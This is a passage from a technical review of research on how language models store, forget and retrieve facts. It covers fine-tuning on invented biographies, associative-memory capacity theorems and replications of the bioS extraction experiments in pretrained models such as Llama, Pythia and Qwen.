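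Ordinary instruction data caused even less forgetting. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, the same model's accuracy on known facts was 79.5%, down from 82% before training and 7.4 percentage points below its peak during training. New facts therefore cause forgetting in pretrained models too, but a model trained on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar material does not lose most of what it knows within a few hundred steps.

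### Stored facts or attention

To recall a fact about a person, the model must attend to the name and look up what it has stored. Training on new people might disrupt either step. Zucchet and colleagues measured the model's attention on the original people's biographies while it trained on 4,000 new people. The attention patterns barely changed, so they suspected that the stored facts had changed instead.

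To test whether this would be enough, they built a network with no attention. It has one hidden layer of 256 units and learns to match each of 8,192 random keys, which stand for names, with one of 30 values. They then trained it on new pairs. As in the language model, performance on the original pairs fell quickly, the new pairs took longer to learn, and replay helped only partly.

This shows that overwriting stored associations can cause the collapse, but not that it must be the cause in a transformer. The small network also has to store much more information per parameter than the language model does. Its 8,192 answers contain about 40,000 bits, and it has about 30,000 parameters.

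Kaplan and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training only part of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on their mixture of known and unknown facts.

| Parts trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward networks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training the feed-forward networks alone reproduces both the learning and the forgetting, while training attention alone produces almost none of either. But the collapse does not require feed-forward networks. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Zucchet, produced a collapse in a transformer without them. Most of the change was in the attention weights that determine what information is passed on, and little was in those that determine where the model attends. This agrees with the stable attention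 patterns, but it also means that attention layers can store the facts at risk of being forgotten.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, reach a different conclusion about attention. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes. For one attribute at a time, they replaced the people in the questions with people the model had not seen. Accuracy on known people fell by more than half for that attribute, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth year, but much less for the other three. The model also paid less attention to the name. Accuracy fell less when they penalized changes in the attention layers' output.

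The two findings may be compatible, because Dang and colleagues compare attention with that of a model fine-tuned only on known people. Such training increases attention to names, so part of the reported decline could come from an increase in the comparison model. Their penalty also restricts the information that attention passes on, not just where the model attends, so it could have protected stored facts as well.

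The order of the data also mattered. Putting questions about known people at the end of training, where they made up 20% of the data, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known people. Mixing the same questions in throughout training worked less well. The late questions also helped with attributes they did not cover, so they must have done more than refresh particular facts.

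### Hidden facts can come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for cases in which a model keeps its knowledge but can no longer apply it to a task. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the fact is gone. To study this, they trained a model on 100,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new ones.

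Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 people. They split each attribute's possible values into two halves and gave each group one half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose attributes came only from the second group's half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly. When the new people's attributes came from both halves, recall only declined slowly.

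Their explanation uses a simplified memory in which each fact has a key, a vector for the person and attribute. All keys share some structure, and α measures how much. If the new facts produce similar errors, each training step pushes every original fact's hidden state in the same direction:

> speed of the common shift ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

The error on one new fact affects that fact's hidden state with a weight of only 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations, α is 0.5 and n is 128, so the common part has 64 times the weight. The model learns which half the new answers come from long before it learns the answers, and the shift toward that half hides the first group's facts.

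Recovery depends on normalization, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. A large common shift therefore shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people's facts, the shift interferes with those too, so training reduces it and the original facts become readable again. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the slow decline.

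To test this in the transformer, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the model's output scores for each attribute, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on invented people whose attributes did not overlap with the answers to the known facts they tracked. Recall of the known facts collapsed, recovered and then declined again. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update largely prevented the collapse, while removing a random direction had no effect.

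This does not fully explain the original result. Zucchet and colleagues did not restrict the new people to half of the possible values, so the errors should mostly have canceled out and caused a slow decline. Their experiment had many more people, which may matter. They also saw some recovery without replay, which suggests that some facts were hidden in their experiment too.

Forgotten facts can also leave traces in larger models. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another. By the end, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts when they had trained each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact.

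How well the model retained an earlier fact depended on whether its training on later facts was repetitive or varied. Whether the earlier fact's own training had been repetitive or varied made little difference. After ten more facts, accuracy on the earlier fact was 8% to 9% if the later training was repetitive and 44% to 48% if it was varied. The repeated statements also changed the weights more, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

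After the model lost the ability to answer any question using a fact taught by repetition, the fact's original statement typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the lost answers could be recovered. Even the model trained on varied examples became worse at unrelated tests, with its score falling from 81% to 62%.

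### Similar names interfere most

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the new subjects' names affect how much a model forgets. They taught it that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while the identifiers reduced it by at most 4. Both sets contained the same number of facts, so a shortage of space cannot explain the difference.

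With 10,000 new facts, they also tried two kinds of partly realistic names. The model forgot more when its representations of the new names, before training, were more similar to those of real cities, with drops of 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points from least to most similar. In their mathematical account, the effect of a new fact on an old one is the product of the correction the new fact requires and the similarity between the two subjects' representations.

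This may help explain why invented people cause so much damage, since their names come from shared lists and a new name closely resembles many known ones. The size of the correction probably matters as well, because the rarely seen people have similar names but caused no collapse, and the model was already right about half of their attributes.

Self-distillation was the most effective remedy Kaplan and colleagues tried. They saved a copy of the model after it had learned the question format, and during later training they penalized differences between the model's predictions and the copy's. This reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well. Self-distillation doesn't require the original training data, so it is more practical than replay for most developers.

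## What can be proved about storage and extraction in very small transformers

New facts do the most damage when the new names resemble old ones. A simple formula shows how this can happen by treating a weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors and returns the second vector of a pair when multiplied by the first. Nichani and colleagues and several later groups have used this approach to prove how many facts a one-layer transformer can hold. Another theorem describes when fine-tuning can extract those facts, but it doesn't reproduce the failure that Allen-Zhu and Li found when the training data had only one biography per person.

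### A matrix as a memory

Suppose that each person has a name vector e and each employer has a value vector u. Multiplying a value vector by a name vector in the right order gives a matrix, called their outer product. The memory is the sum of these matrices over all n stored facts:

> W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + uₙeₙᵀ

Multiplying W by a name vector e retrieves the employer:

> We = u₁(e₁·e) + u₂(e₂·e) + … + uₙ(eₙ·e)

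The dot product in each bracket measures how much two names overlap. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 for a name with itself and 0 for perpendicular names. The result is therefore the value vector of the person's own employer plus a share of everyone else's. Each employer's score is the dot product of its value vector with this result, and the employer with the highest score is the answer.

As an example, take vectors of two numbers, with Microsoft at (1, 0) and Boeing at (0, 1). If the memory holds only Marian Kestrel and Ruth Pike, Kestrel's name gives Microsoft a score of 1 and Boeing a score of 0.6, so the answer is right. Adding Owen Tully, who also works for Boeing, makes it wrong:

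| Person | Name vector | Employer | Microsoft's score | Boeing's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | (1, 0) | Microsoft | 1 | 1.4 |
| Pike | (0.6, 0.8) | Boeing | 0.6 | 1 |
| Tully | (0.8, −0.6) | Boeing | 0.8 | 1 |

No other matrix would do better. Kestrel's vector is exactly 0.6 times Pike's plus 0.8 times Tully's, so any matrix that scores Boeing highest for both of them must also score it highest for her. The only fix is to use vectors with more dimensions, which gives the names' vectors more room to point in different directions.

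### How many facts fit

Two random vectors of d numbers typically overlap by about 1/√d. The right answer scores about 1, while a wrong answer's score is a sum of small positive and negative terms, typically about √n/d in size. The right answer must score higher than all n wrong ones, the highest of which scores about √(2n ln n)/d. Setting that highest score equal to 1 gives d² = 2n ln n.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, prove that this is the exact limit for large matrices with random vectors. A matrix that retrieves every pair exists above the limit but not below it. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) finds the same constant with methods from statistical physics. The plain sum of outer products needs about four times as many parameters, because a few names have unusually bad overlaps. Barnfield and colleagues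 reach the limit by reserving a small part of the matrix to correct those names.

For a 768 by 768 matrix, the formula gives about 29,000 pairs, or 20 parameters per pair. Picking one of n answers takes log₂ n bits, so the limit is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per parameter, whatever the size of the matrix. Trained transformers store about 2 bits per parameter, but they also learn their vectors and have nonlinear steps.

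These limits assume that every name has a different answer. If names share answers, the capacity of a single matrix may be as low as d, as Nichani and colleagues point out. The example shows why, since Pike's and Tully's overlaps with Kestrel both count towards Boeing. In bioS, about 380 people share each employer.

A transformer can get around this with its other parts. In the task that Nichani and colleagues study, a sequence contains one token for a person and one for a relation, such as "employer", among random noise tokens. They prove that one layer can answer every question if it has as many attention parameters, or as many feed-forward parameters, as there are facts, up to logarithmic factors.

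In the attention-only version, each of the two tokens adds points to possible answers. "Kestrel" adds a point to each of her attributes, "employer" adds a point to every employer, and only Microsoft, her employer, gets two. This works only if no value can answer two different relations, so it would fail if a city appeared as both a birthplace and a workplace. In the version with a feed-forward network, attention passes on the sum of the two tokens' vectors, and the feed-forward network looks up the answer.

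The proof also requires attention heads whose combined width is at least the number of people plus the number of relations, because the heads have to distinguish each name from the noise. For bioS that minimum is more than 100,000, while each layer of Allen-Zhu and Li's smaller model has a combined width of 768. The theorem therefore shows that nearly one fact per parameter is possible, but not that their model stores facts this way. When Nichani and colleagues trained small one-layer models of many shapes, they found that the number of facts stored did grow in proportion to the total number of parameters.

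### Why the relation comes first

Nichani and colleagues proved that their simplified model at first predicts answers from the relation alone, as the biography models do during their plateau. Each relation appears with every person, so the model's parameters for relations grow quickly while those for names stay close to zero.

The proof requires at least 8R√(2D) people, where R is the number of relations and D is the largest number of values that any relation has. For bioS, which has six attributes and 67,200 possible birth dates, the minimum is about 17,600 people, well below the 100,000 in the dataset. In an experiment with four relations and eight values for each, the loss started at ln 32 (3.47), stayed for a while at ln 8 (2.08), which is the no-knowledge baseline for this task, and then fell to zero.

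The simplified model trains on the exact average over all possible sequences, so its plateau can't come from each person appearing too rarely in the training data. This supports the view that slow optimization contributes to the plateau. But the theorem doesn't predict how long the plateau lasts, so it can't be tested against the observation that the plateau lengthens as the population grows.

### Limited data and learned name vectors

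Perpendicular vectors make such proofs easier but waste space, since d numbers allow only d perpendicular names. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analyze random, overlapping vectors and a limited number of training examples. Their model has to find one marked token in a sequence of length L and give its label. With V possible tokens and N examples, three steps of gradient descent are enough for the attention-only model if, up to logarithmic factors,

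> d² ≥ max(V, V^(2/3) L^(8/3) / N^(4/3))

The first term is the storage limit. The second comes from having to find the right token among the others, and it shrinks with more examples. If N is about V, the second term matters only for sequences longer than about V^(5/8). For 100,000 one-token names, that is about 1,300 tokens, far more than the 73 in an average bioS biography. The effect may also be temporary, because in their experiments longer training brought capacity close to the storage limit even for long sequences.

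A different change is to let the model learn its name vectors. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that the name vectors can then store the facts. Kestrel's vector is a sum of vectors for Durham, Music, Microsoft and her other attributes, and a small feed-forward network picks out the one for the queried relation. The vectors and the network need only about R log N dimensions for N people. The total number of parameters is still similar, because the model has to store N name vectors.

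Training produces this solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, models with learned vectors memorized every fact at 128 dimensions, while models with frozen random vectors needed 512. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained network, invented new facts and built name vectors to match. The network answered many questions about the new facts without retraining. This makes it more plausible that the minority in the celebrity experiment benefited from a shared retrieval method, since a network that has learned to select attributes can do so for anyone whose name vector has the right form.

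When the vectors were too short to hold everything, the model gave a different attribute of the right subject in 78% to 84% of its errors. Such errors would be easy to miss in the biography experiments, where exact-match scoring treats all wrong answers alike.

### Covering the phrases

Xu and Chen's theorem on one-layer transformers shows what fine-tuning has to add before a model can answer questions about stored facts. Their pretraining sentences consist of some context, a name, a phrase such as "hails from" and an answer. The model learns to predict the phrase after the name, and the answer after the name and phrase together. As a result, a name on its own raises the scores of both its phrase and its answer.

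A question consists of a name and a new token that marks the question format. Suppose "Kestrel" gives "hails from" a score of 5 and "Durham" a score of 4, so the model continues with "hails from" instead of answering. Fine-tuning on questions about other people described with "hails from" makes the format token lower that phrase's score. Once the score has dropped by more than 1, the model answers "Durham", even if no fine-tuning question was about Kestrel. If no fine-tuning question is about someone described with "hails from", the phrase keeps its high score, and the model still stores Kestrel's birthplace but can't retrieve it when asked.

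Fine-tuning therefore has to cover every phrase, but not every person. More phrases per person help because each question then lowers several at once. With 50 phrases and 50 questions about people who have one phrase each, a given phrase has a 36% chance of being missed. With five phrases per person, the chance is 0.5%.

The theorem requires each phrase to appear more than once. With R phrases, K per person and n questions, each phrase appears nK/R times on average, and the proof needs every phrase to appear at least half that often. The chance that a particular phrase falls short is at most exp(−nK²/2R²), and multiplying this by R gives the theorem's bound on the share of wrong answers. If nK is only a fifth of R, at least four-fifths of the phrases never appear, and the proof gives an error rate of at least 80%.

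The same mechanism explains why low-rank fine-tuning can be enough. Every question contains the same format token, so the model mostly has to learn a single outer product linking that token to a list of phrases to suppress. The theorem requires many more questions in the low-rank case, but Xu and Chen think this is an artifact of the proof. In a test with 30 phrases, low-rank and full fine-tuning were within one percentage point of each other at every size, and both reached 100% with 40 questions.

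The bound is also loose. In that test, with 40 questions and 30 phrases, it is above 100% unless each person has at least 13 phrases. In the experiments, accuracy changed in the predicted directions, rising with more questions and more phrases per person and falling as the total number of phrases grew. A 12-layer GPT-2 showed the same trends.

The theorem matches the bioS results less well, because it wrongly predicts that extraction will succeed when each person has only one biography. It also does not explain the celebrity effect. In the theorem, well-described people help the others by appearing in the fine-tuning questions, but in the experiments the celebrities helped even when they did not appear in those questions.

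The account of low-rank fine-tuning fits better. With a small update, a model can learn what to do with a question, but it can't easily learn 100,000 missing links between names and attributes. This would explain why LoRA worked well after training on varied biographies of each person and failed after training on only one per person.

### Names, sentence order and depth

All of these theorems assume that each subject has its own token. Names in bioS have at least three tokens, each shared by many people, and a single matrix that adds up their contributions would usually fail. Even if the vectors for different name parts don't overlap, the people who share one of Kestrel's names add about 2.3 points on average to each employer's score. Kestrel herself adds 3 more to Microsoft's, for a typical total of 5.3. But with 263 employers, about two of the others will reach 7 or more by chance. The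 model first has to combine the parts into a vector for the whole name, and the theorems assume this has already been done.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that for longer names, the model may combine the attributes in the middle layers instead of in the token vectors. In five pretrained language models, they read people's attributes at the last token of the name more accurately in the middle and later layers than in the input vectors. A deep model may therefore use both kinds of memory, with early layers looking up a person's attributes and later layers selecting among them.

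The theorems also ignore sentence order. They assume data in which only the name identifies the person, but in a single bioS biography the earlier facts are also clues. A matrix that stored "Microsoft" with a vector for Kestrel's birth date and university would need the same space and predict the biography equally well, but Kestrel's name alone would retrieve only noise. The capacity theorems count how many pairs fit, whether or not the first vector in each pair is a name.

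Depth matters when one fact leads to another, as when Kestrel's employer determines her company city. Ravfogel and colleagues construct models that answer questions about such chains directly, using one layer per step. These models need either a feed-forward network about as wide as the number of facts or name vectors that grow exponentially with the length of the chain. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, a single layer is enough for a chain of any length. This fits the probe results for the model trained on single biographies, which could use each fact to predict the next only once the first was in the text. But twelve layers would be enough for several steps in these constructions, so a lack of depth alone doesn't explain why that model couldn't answer questions.

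## Repeating the test on models that already know language

The models in the original two-stage experiments had been trained only on biographies before fine-tuning. A pretrained language model has already been trained on many questions with their answers, so it may have learned how a question about a birthplace relates to a sentence that states one. Several groups have therefore taught pretrained models new facts and then tested them with questions. Most of these models do better than the bioS model did, but they still answer far fewer questions correctly than their recall of the training text would suggest.

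### The same kind of biographies in larger models

Zhang and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They invented 10,000 people and wrote one biography of each, with six sentences in a fixed order: birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type. Blood type replaces the company city used in bioS, so no attribute can be inferred from another. Guessing would score about 2.5% on the six questions, mostly because there are only eight blood types.

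The researchers taught facts about these people to two existing models with about 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2 3B and Pythia 2.8B. Under both two-stage and mixed training, the models learned to complete the biographies and answer the training questions. On questions about the held-out half of the people, the models scored more than 38 percentage points higher with mixed training than with two-stage training.

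| Model | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 35.6% | 74.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 10.6% | 49.5% |

Pythia's score after two-stage training is almost the same as the 9.7% that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so knowing English does not by itself prevent the failure. Llama scored more than three times as high as Pythia. Meta trained Llama, a newer model, on much more text, which may have taught it more about questions. But Llama also needed fewer passes over the biographies, about 22 compared with Pythia's 45, if each training example was one biography. Both are far fewer than the original experiment's 540 passes, so the failure does not require extreme repetition.

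To find out why mixed training works better, Zhang and colleagues looked for parameters that the model uses for both biographies and questions. They suspected that training on both together leads the model to reuse some parameters, while two-stage training stores the biographies in one set of parameters and then mostly adjusts others for the questions.

The researchers ranked all parameters by how strongly training on biographies pushed them, then did the same for training on questions. They called a parameter shared if it was among the top 100 million in both rankings. Less than 2% of the model's parameters were shared.

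Resetting the shared parameters to their pretrained values lowered Llama's accuracy on held-out people by 66 points after mixed training, but by less than 7 points after two-stage training. Resetting the same number of random parameters made almost no difference. The pattern was the same but much weaker in Pythia, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points after mixed training and 1.8 points after two-stage training. The mixed-trained Pythia kept about four-fifths of its accuracy after the reset, so the shared parameters can't be the whole explanation.

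The researchers also compared how one Llama attention head, which contains many shared parameters, processed a held-out person's biography and a question about her. After mixed training, the head's attention followed a similar pattern in both texts, and the model answered correctly. After two-stage training, its attention was more diffuse and less similar across the two texts, and the model answered incorrectly.

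### Mixed training from scratch at other sizes

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) repeated the mixed-training experiment in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, training models from scratch at four sizes, from 20 million to 210 million parameters. They needed models with known contents to study unlearning, the removal of particular facts from a trained model. The training data were biographies of 10,000 invented people and questions about half of them. The models scored about 80% on questions about the other half.

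This score is not directly comparable with the 86.6% in the original experiment, because the scoring gives partial credit. It uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. For example, "University of South Alabama" would score 50% when the right answer is "University of North Texas". The share of completely correct answers may therefore be lower than 80%. The study also did not test two-stage training, so it confirms only that mixed training succeeds.

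Frequent exposure sped up extraction in this test but wasn't necessary for it. One-sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wordings. The models learned to answer questions about them sooner, but by the end of training could answer questions about the other held-out people almost as well.

The unlearning experiments also separate the two abilities, this time by removing question answering from a model that already had it. Krishnan and colleagues trained the 20-million-parameter model to answer "I don't know" when asked about certain people. Afterward, it could no longer answer questions about them but still completed their biographies with a score of at least 98%, even though this training included no biographies.

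### New Wikipedia articles for Llama

In a footnote, Allen-Zhu and Li cite Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) as confirmation that their own results also apply to a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, the paper they cite, supports Allen-Zhu and Li's advice about when to introduce questions, but it does not reproduce the near-total failure.

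Jiang and colleagues used the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. Most of this material was new to Llama-2. They tested the model on questions about 256 articles and had another 1,720 articles, with about five questions each, available for training. The table gives the share of answers that matched exactly.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
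| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then training questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Training questions and their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

The 7B model trained on the new articles until its loss on them was practically zero, so it could predict every word. It still got more than two-thirds of the questions wrong, and fine-tuning on questions about other films raised its score by less than 3 points. When the researchers put the article in the prompt, the same model scored 72.2%. Strict scoring and badly written questions can therefore explain some of its errors, but not most of them.

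Jiang and colleagues note that their result differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's because two-stage training helped Llama somewhat. They suggest that Llama had already learned from its pretraining data how to retrieve facts to answer questions. The second row of the table fits this explanation. That model was trained on only 64 question-answer pairs, which the researchers added to keep it from forgetting the format, yet its score rose by 18 points.

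The best results came from training on questions before the new articles. For the 7B model, adding an initial phase with questions alone raised the score further, to 48.1%. But when the model trained on the questions without their articles and then on the new articles, it scored 28.6%, hardly better than with the new articles alone. It seems to have needed examples of how an article corresponds to the questions about it.

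This correspondence is not always obvious. An article about *Oppenheimer* says "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without repeating the film's title, so the model has to connect Lame with a title from much earlier in the text. It has to make the same kind of connection in a biography that refers to Marian Kestrel only as "she" after the first sentence.

### One question wording after rote learning

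Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) present a more direct challenge in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They made pretrained models memorize facts in a form with almost no language, then taught them to answer ordinary questions with very little further training.

The facts are invented pairs, such as a person and their mother or a book and its author, with 100 pairs for each of five relations. In the first phase, the model trains on strings like "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a new, meaningless token shared by all pairs in a relation. In the second phase, it trains on questions about some of the pairs.

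After 20 passes through the pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly answered 36% of questions in ordinary wordings. A second phase of training, with one pass through 50 of the pairs in each relation and a single question wording, raised this to 76%. The improvement extended to the pairs left out of this phase. All eight models that Wu and colleagues tested, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved. For the author relation, eight passes through just one pair with one wording were enough to reach about 76% on new wordings.

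More memorization also helped. For the author relation, accuracy on new wordings after the second phase was 35% with three passes in the first phase, 89% with six and 98% with 20. Repetition alone therefore doesn't permanently prevent a model from recalling a fact in new wordings. This contradicts a broad reading of the bioS result, that word-for-word memorization is the problem and fine-tuning comes too late to fix it.

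This result is consistent with the narrower explanation that the bioS model learned to predict an attribute from the facts before it. In the string about Gene Finley, only a token shared with 99 other pairs separates the name from the answer, so the model must use the name to determine the answer. Every pair therefore resembles the birth dates in bioS, which directly follow the name and which the original model extracted best.

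Qwen also has little to learn in the second phase. It has already learned what a mother is and how people ask about one, so it only has to learn that [X] stands for this relation. Every pair uses the same token, so learning this from a few pairs helps with all of them. In Xu and Chen's theorem, fine-tuning has to cover every phrase that states a fact, and here there is only one.

An experiment without the token supports this account. When the model memorized names followed directly by answers, with no marker of the relation, the second phase slightly improved its predictions for the training question but not for other wordings. Placing the answer next to the name is therefore not enough without a consistent marker of what the answer is about.

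The 76% figure needs some caution because an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens. In a repetition with five random seeds, the model scored 71% on real questions in new wordings, but also 26% on prompts that followed the name with small talk about the weather or weekend plans. Given only the name, it scored 97%, presumably because it continued with [X] and the answer as in the first phase. When the model had to choose among 100 possible answers, its accuracy on new wordings rose from 35% to 57%. That is a clear improvement from so little training, but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

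### Learning how to retrieve before learning the fact

If one question can make a whole set of memorized facts retrievable, the model must be learning something that all of them share. Jang, Kim and Lee isolated this part of the learning in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026) and reported that a model can acquire it before seeing the facts.

The main experiments use Pythia-410M and invented countries with invented capitals. One copy of the model first trains on 1,000 facts in the form "The capital of A is B". A second copy trains on the same facts in that form and four others, including a question and a line such as "Capital of A: B". Both copies then train identically on 1,000 new facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y", so any difference in how they retrieve the new facts must come from the earlier stage.

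| Request for a new fact | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The two models learned the new facts equally well (first row), but the one with less varied earlier training could hardly retrieve them after a colon. Training it on the new facts for four times as long did not help. The varied training helped only a little on the last two requests, which share no pair of neighboring tokens with any earlier form, and slightly hurt retrieval on the second.

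The facts taught in the earlier stage do not have to be true or even relevant. When Jang and colleagues paired every country in that stage with another country's capital, accuracy on the two colon requests in the middle of the table still averaged 68.1%. When they used currencies instead of capitals, it averaged 94.4%. The model learns how to respond to a kind of request and can apply this to facts and relations introduced later.

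To see what the earlier training had changed, the researchers copied hidden states between prompts in the model trained only on statements. Copying the state just before the answer from "The capital of X is" to "- Capital of X:" raised accuracy on the second prompt from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect.

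A state copied from a statement about another country still restored 95.1% of the answers, and one from a statement about a currency restored 94.6%. Part of this effect comes from replacing the colon with "is", because states in the early layers still closely reflect the last token. These swaps took place at layer 4, where a state from a prompt with no country in it restored 73.4% of the answers. By layer 6, such a state restored only 2%, while states from prompts with a country still restored at least 70%.

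Jang and colleagues then shifted the hidden state during training instead. While the model trained on the usual statements about new countries, they moved the hidden state before each answer toward the state that another form of request produces. They removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, although the model had seen the new facts only in statement form. A random shift raised accuracy only to 10.0%.

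The random shift worked much better in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2%, compared with 99.3% for the targeted shift. Any variation in the state during training may make a fact less dependent on one exact wording, which could partly explain why varied biographies help. Qwen's higher starting accuracy suggests that its pretraining had already taught it to handle some of these requests.

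These results help reconcile the rote-learning experiment with bioS. Jang and colleagues' model can produce a capital from the country's name alone, so the link from name to fact exists. The model lacks the right state before the answer, but the same adjustment fixes this for every country. Wu and colleagues' second phase probably teaches a similar adjustment, which would explain why one example can be enough. In bioS, the links seem to be missing. If the model had linked each employer to a birth date and university instead of a name, no single adjustment could supply employers for 50,000 held-out people.

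The swap could test this directly in a bioS model by copying the state before the answer from a biography into a question about Kestrel's employer. The biography would have to be someone else's, because the state in Kestrel's own already contains her employer. The swap should restore the right employer if the only problem is the form of the question, and it should fail if the links are missing.

### Using one new fact to find another

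A model may be able to answer a direct question about a fact but unable to use that fact as a step towards another answer. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (July 2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues taught real but obscure biomedical and academic facts to six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models trained on the facts as questions and answers, so they did not have to handle a new format when tested.

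For example, a model learns that the answer to "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?" is IGFBP3, and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question is then which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryo. The models correctly answered 97% to nearly 100% of the questions about a single fact, but only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained facts together.

Dai and colleagues suspected that the information was in the network but in the wrong layers. They took the hidden state at the first entity in the question, here "embryo", from one layer, then ran the same question again and copied that state into another layer. This adds no new information to the model. With the best choice of layers, chained accuracy increased to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its original value. Qwen-2.5-7B, for instance, rose from 12.4% to 50.4% on the biomedical facts.

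These scores are upper bounds, because choosing the best layers requires knowing the right answers. But the researchers also turned the idea into a training method, which pushes a middle layer's state to resemble a later layer's. It uses a fixed pair of layers for each model and needs no intervention at test time. It improved chained accuracy in all four models tested and nearly doubled it in Qwen2.5.

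This fits the suggestion that the bioS model trained on single biographies could not follow its chain of clues internally because each fact became available too late in the network. Dai and colleagues found that pretrained models can have this problem too, and that training can reduce it. Their models answered direct questions about single facts almost perfectly, so these results do not explain why a model would fail at such questions.

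### What survives the change of model

The most consistent result is that a model answers questions more accurately when it sees questions before or while it learns the facts, rather than only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found this with invented people and Jiang and colleagues with real articles, in models up to 560 times the size of the original one. In both studies, perfect recall of the text did not reliably predict accurate answers.

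The size of the failure depends much more on the setup. The table compares models that learned the facts first and were trained on questions last.

| Experiment | Text between name and answer | Questions in pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 124M model | Up to five other attributes | No | 9.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Pythia 2.8B | Up to five other attributes | Yes | 10.6% |
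| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.2 3B | Up to five other attributes | Yes | 35.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | Ordinary article text | Yes | 30.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | One linking token | Yes | 76% |

Pretraining can reduce the failure, but Pythia's score shows that it does not always do so. The smallest pretrained model in the table has the highest score, so size is not the main requirement for success. The text between the name and the answer better fits the differences in scores. Other differences confound that comparison, however, because Wu and colleagues taught only 500 facts, compared with the 60,000 in Zhang and colleagues' biographies, and scored the answers more generously.

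Two changes to these experiments would make the cause clearer. The first is to train Zhang and colleagues' models on several copies of each biography, with the sentences shuffled. If the models also rely on earlier facts as clues, this should greatly improve the results of two-stage training. The second is to extend Wu and colleagues' pairs into fixed lists, where a name could be followed by a mother, a school and a birthplace, each after its own linking token. If training on a few questions still made the last item as easy to retrieve as the first, the facts in between would not explain why the biographies are so hard to question.

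## Template-filled and model-written biographies compared

Most of the detailed results about extraction come from bioS, a set of biographies that a program generates from sentence templates. Real biographies state facts in far more varied ways, so Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their main experiments on bioR, a set written by a Llama model. Models fail and succeed under much the same conditions on both datasets. But bioR describes the same invented people as bioS, so the comparison tests only the effect of the writing.

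### How Llama wrote the biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li gave a 30-billion-parameter Llama model the six attributes of each person and asked for a 50-word biography, varying the wording of the request. If a biography lacked an attribute, they sampled again until all six appeared. The biographies average 72.3 tokens, very close to the bioS average of 73.0. Most open with the full name, but the facts follow in no fixed order, and later sentences may repeat a first or last name.

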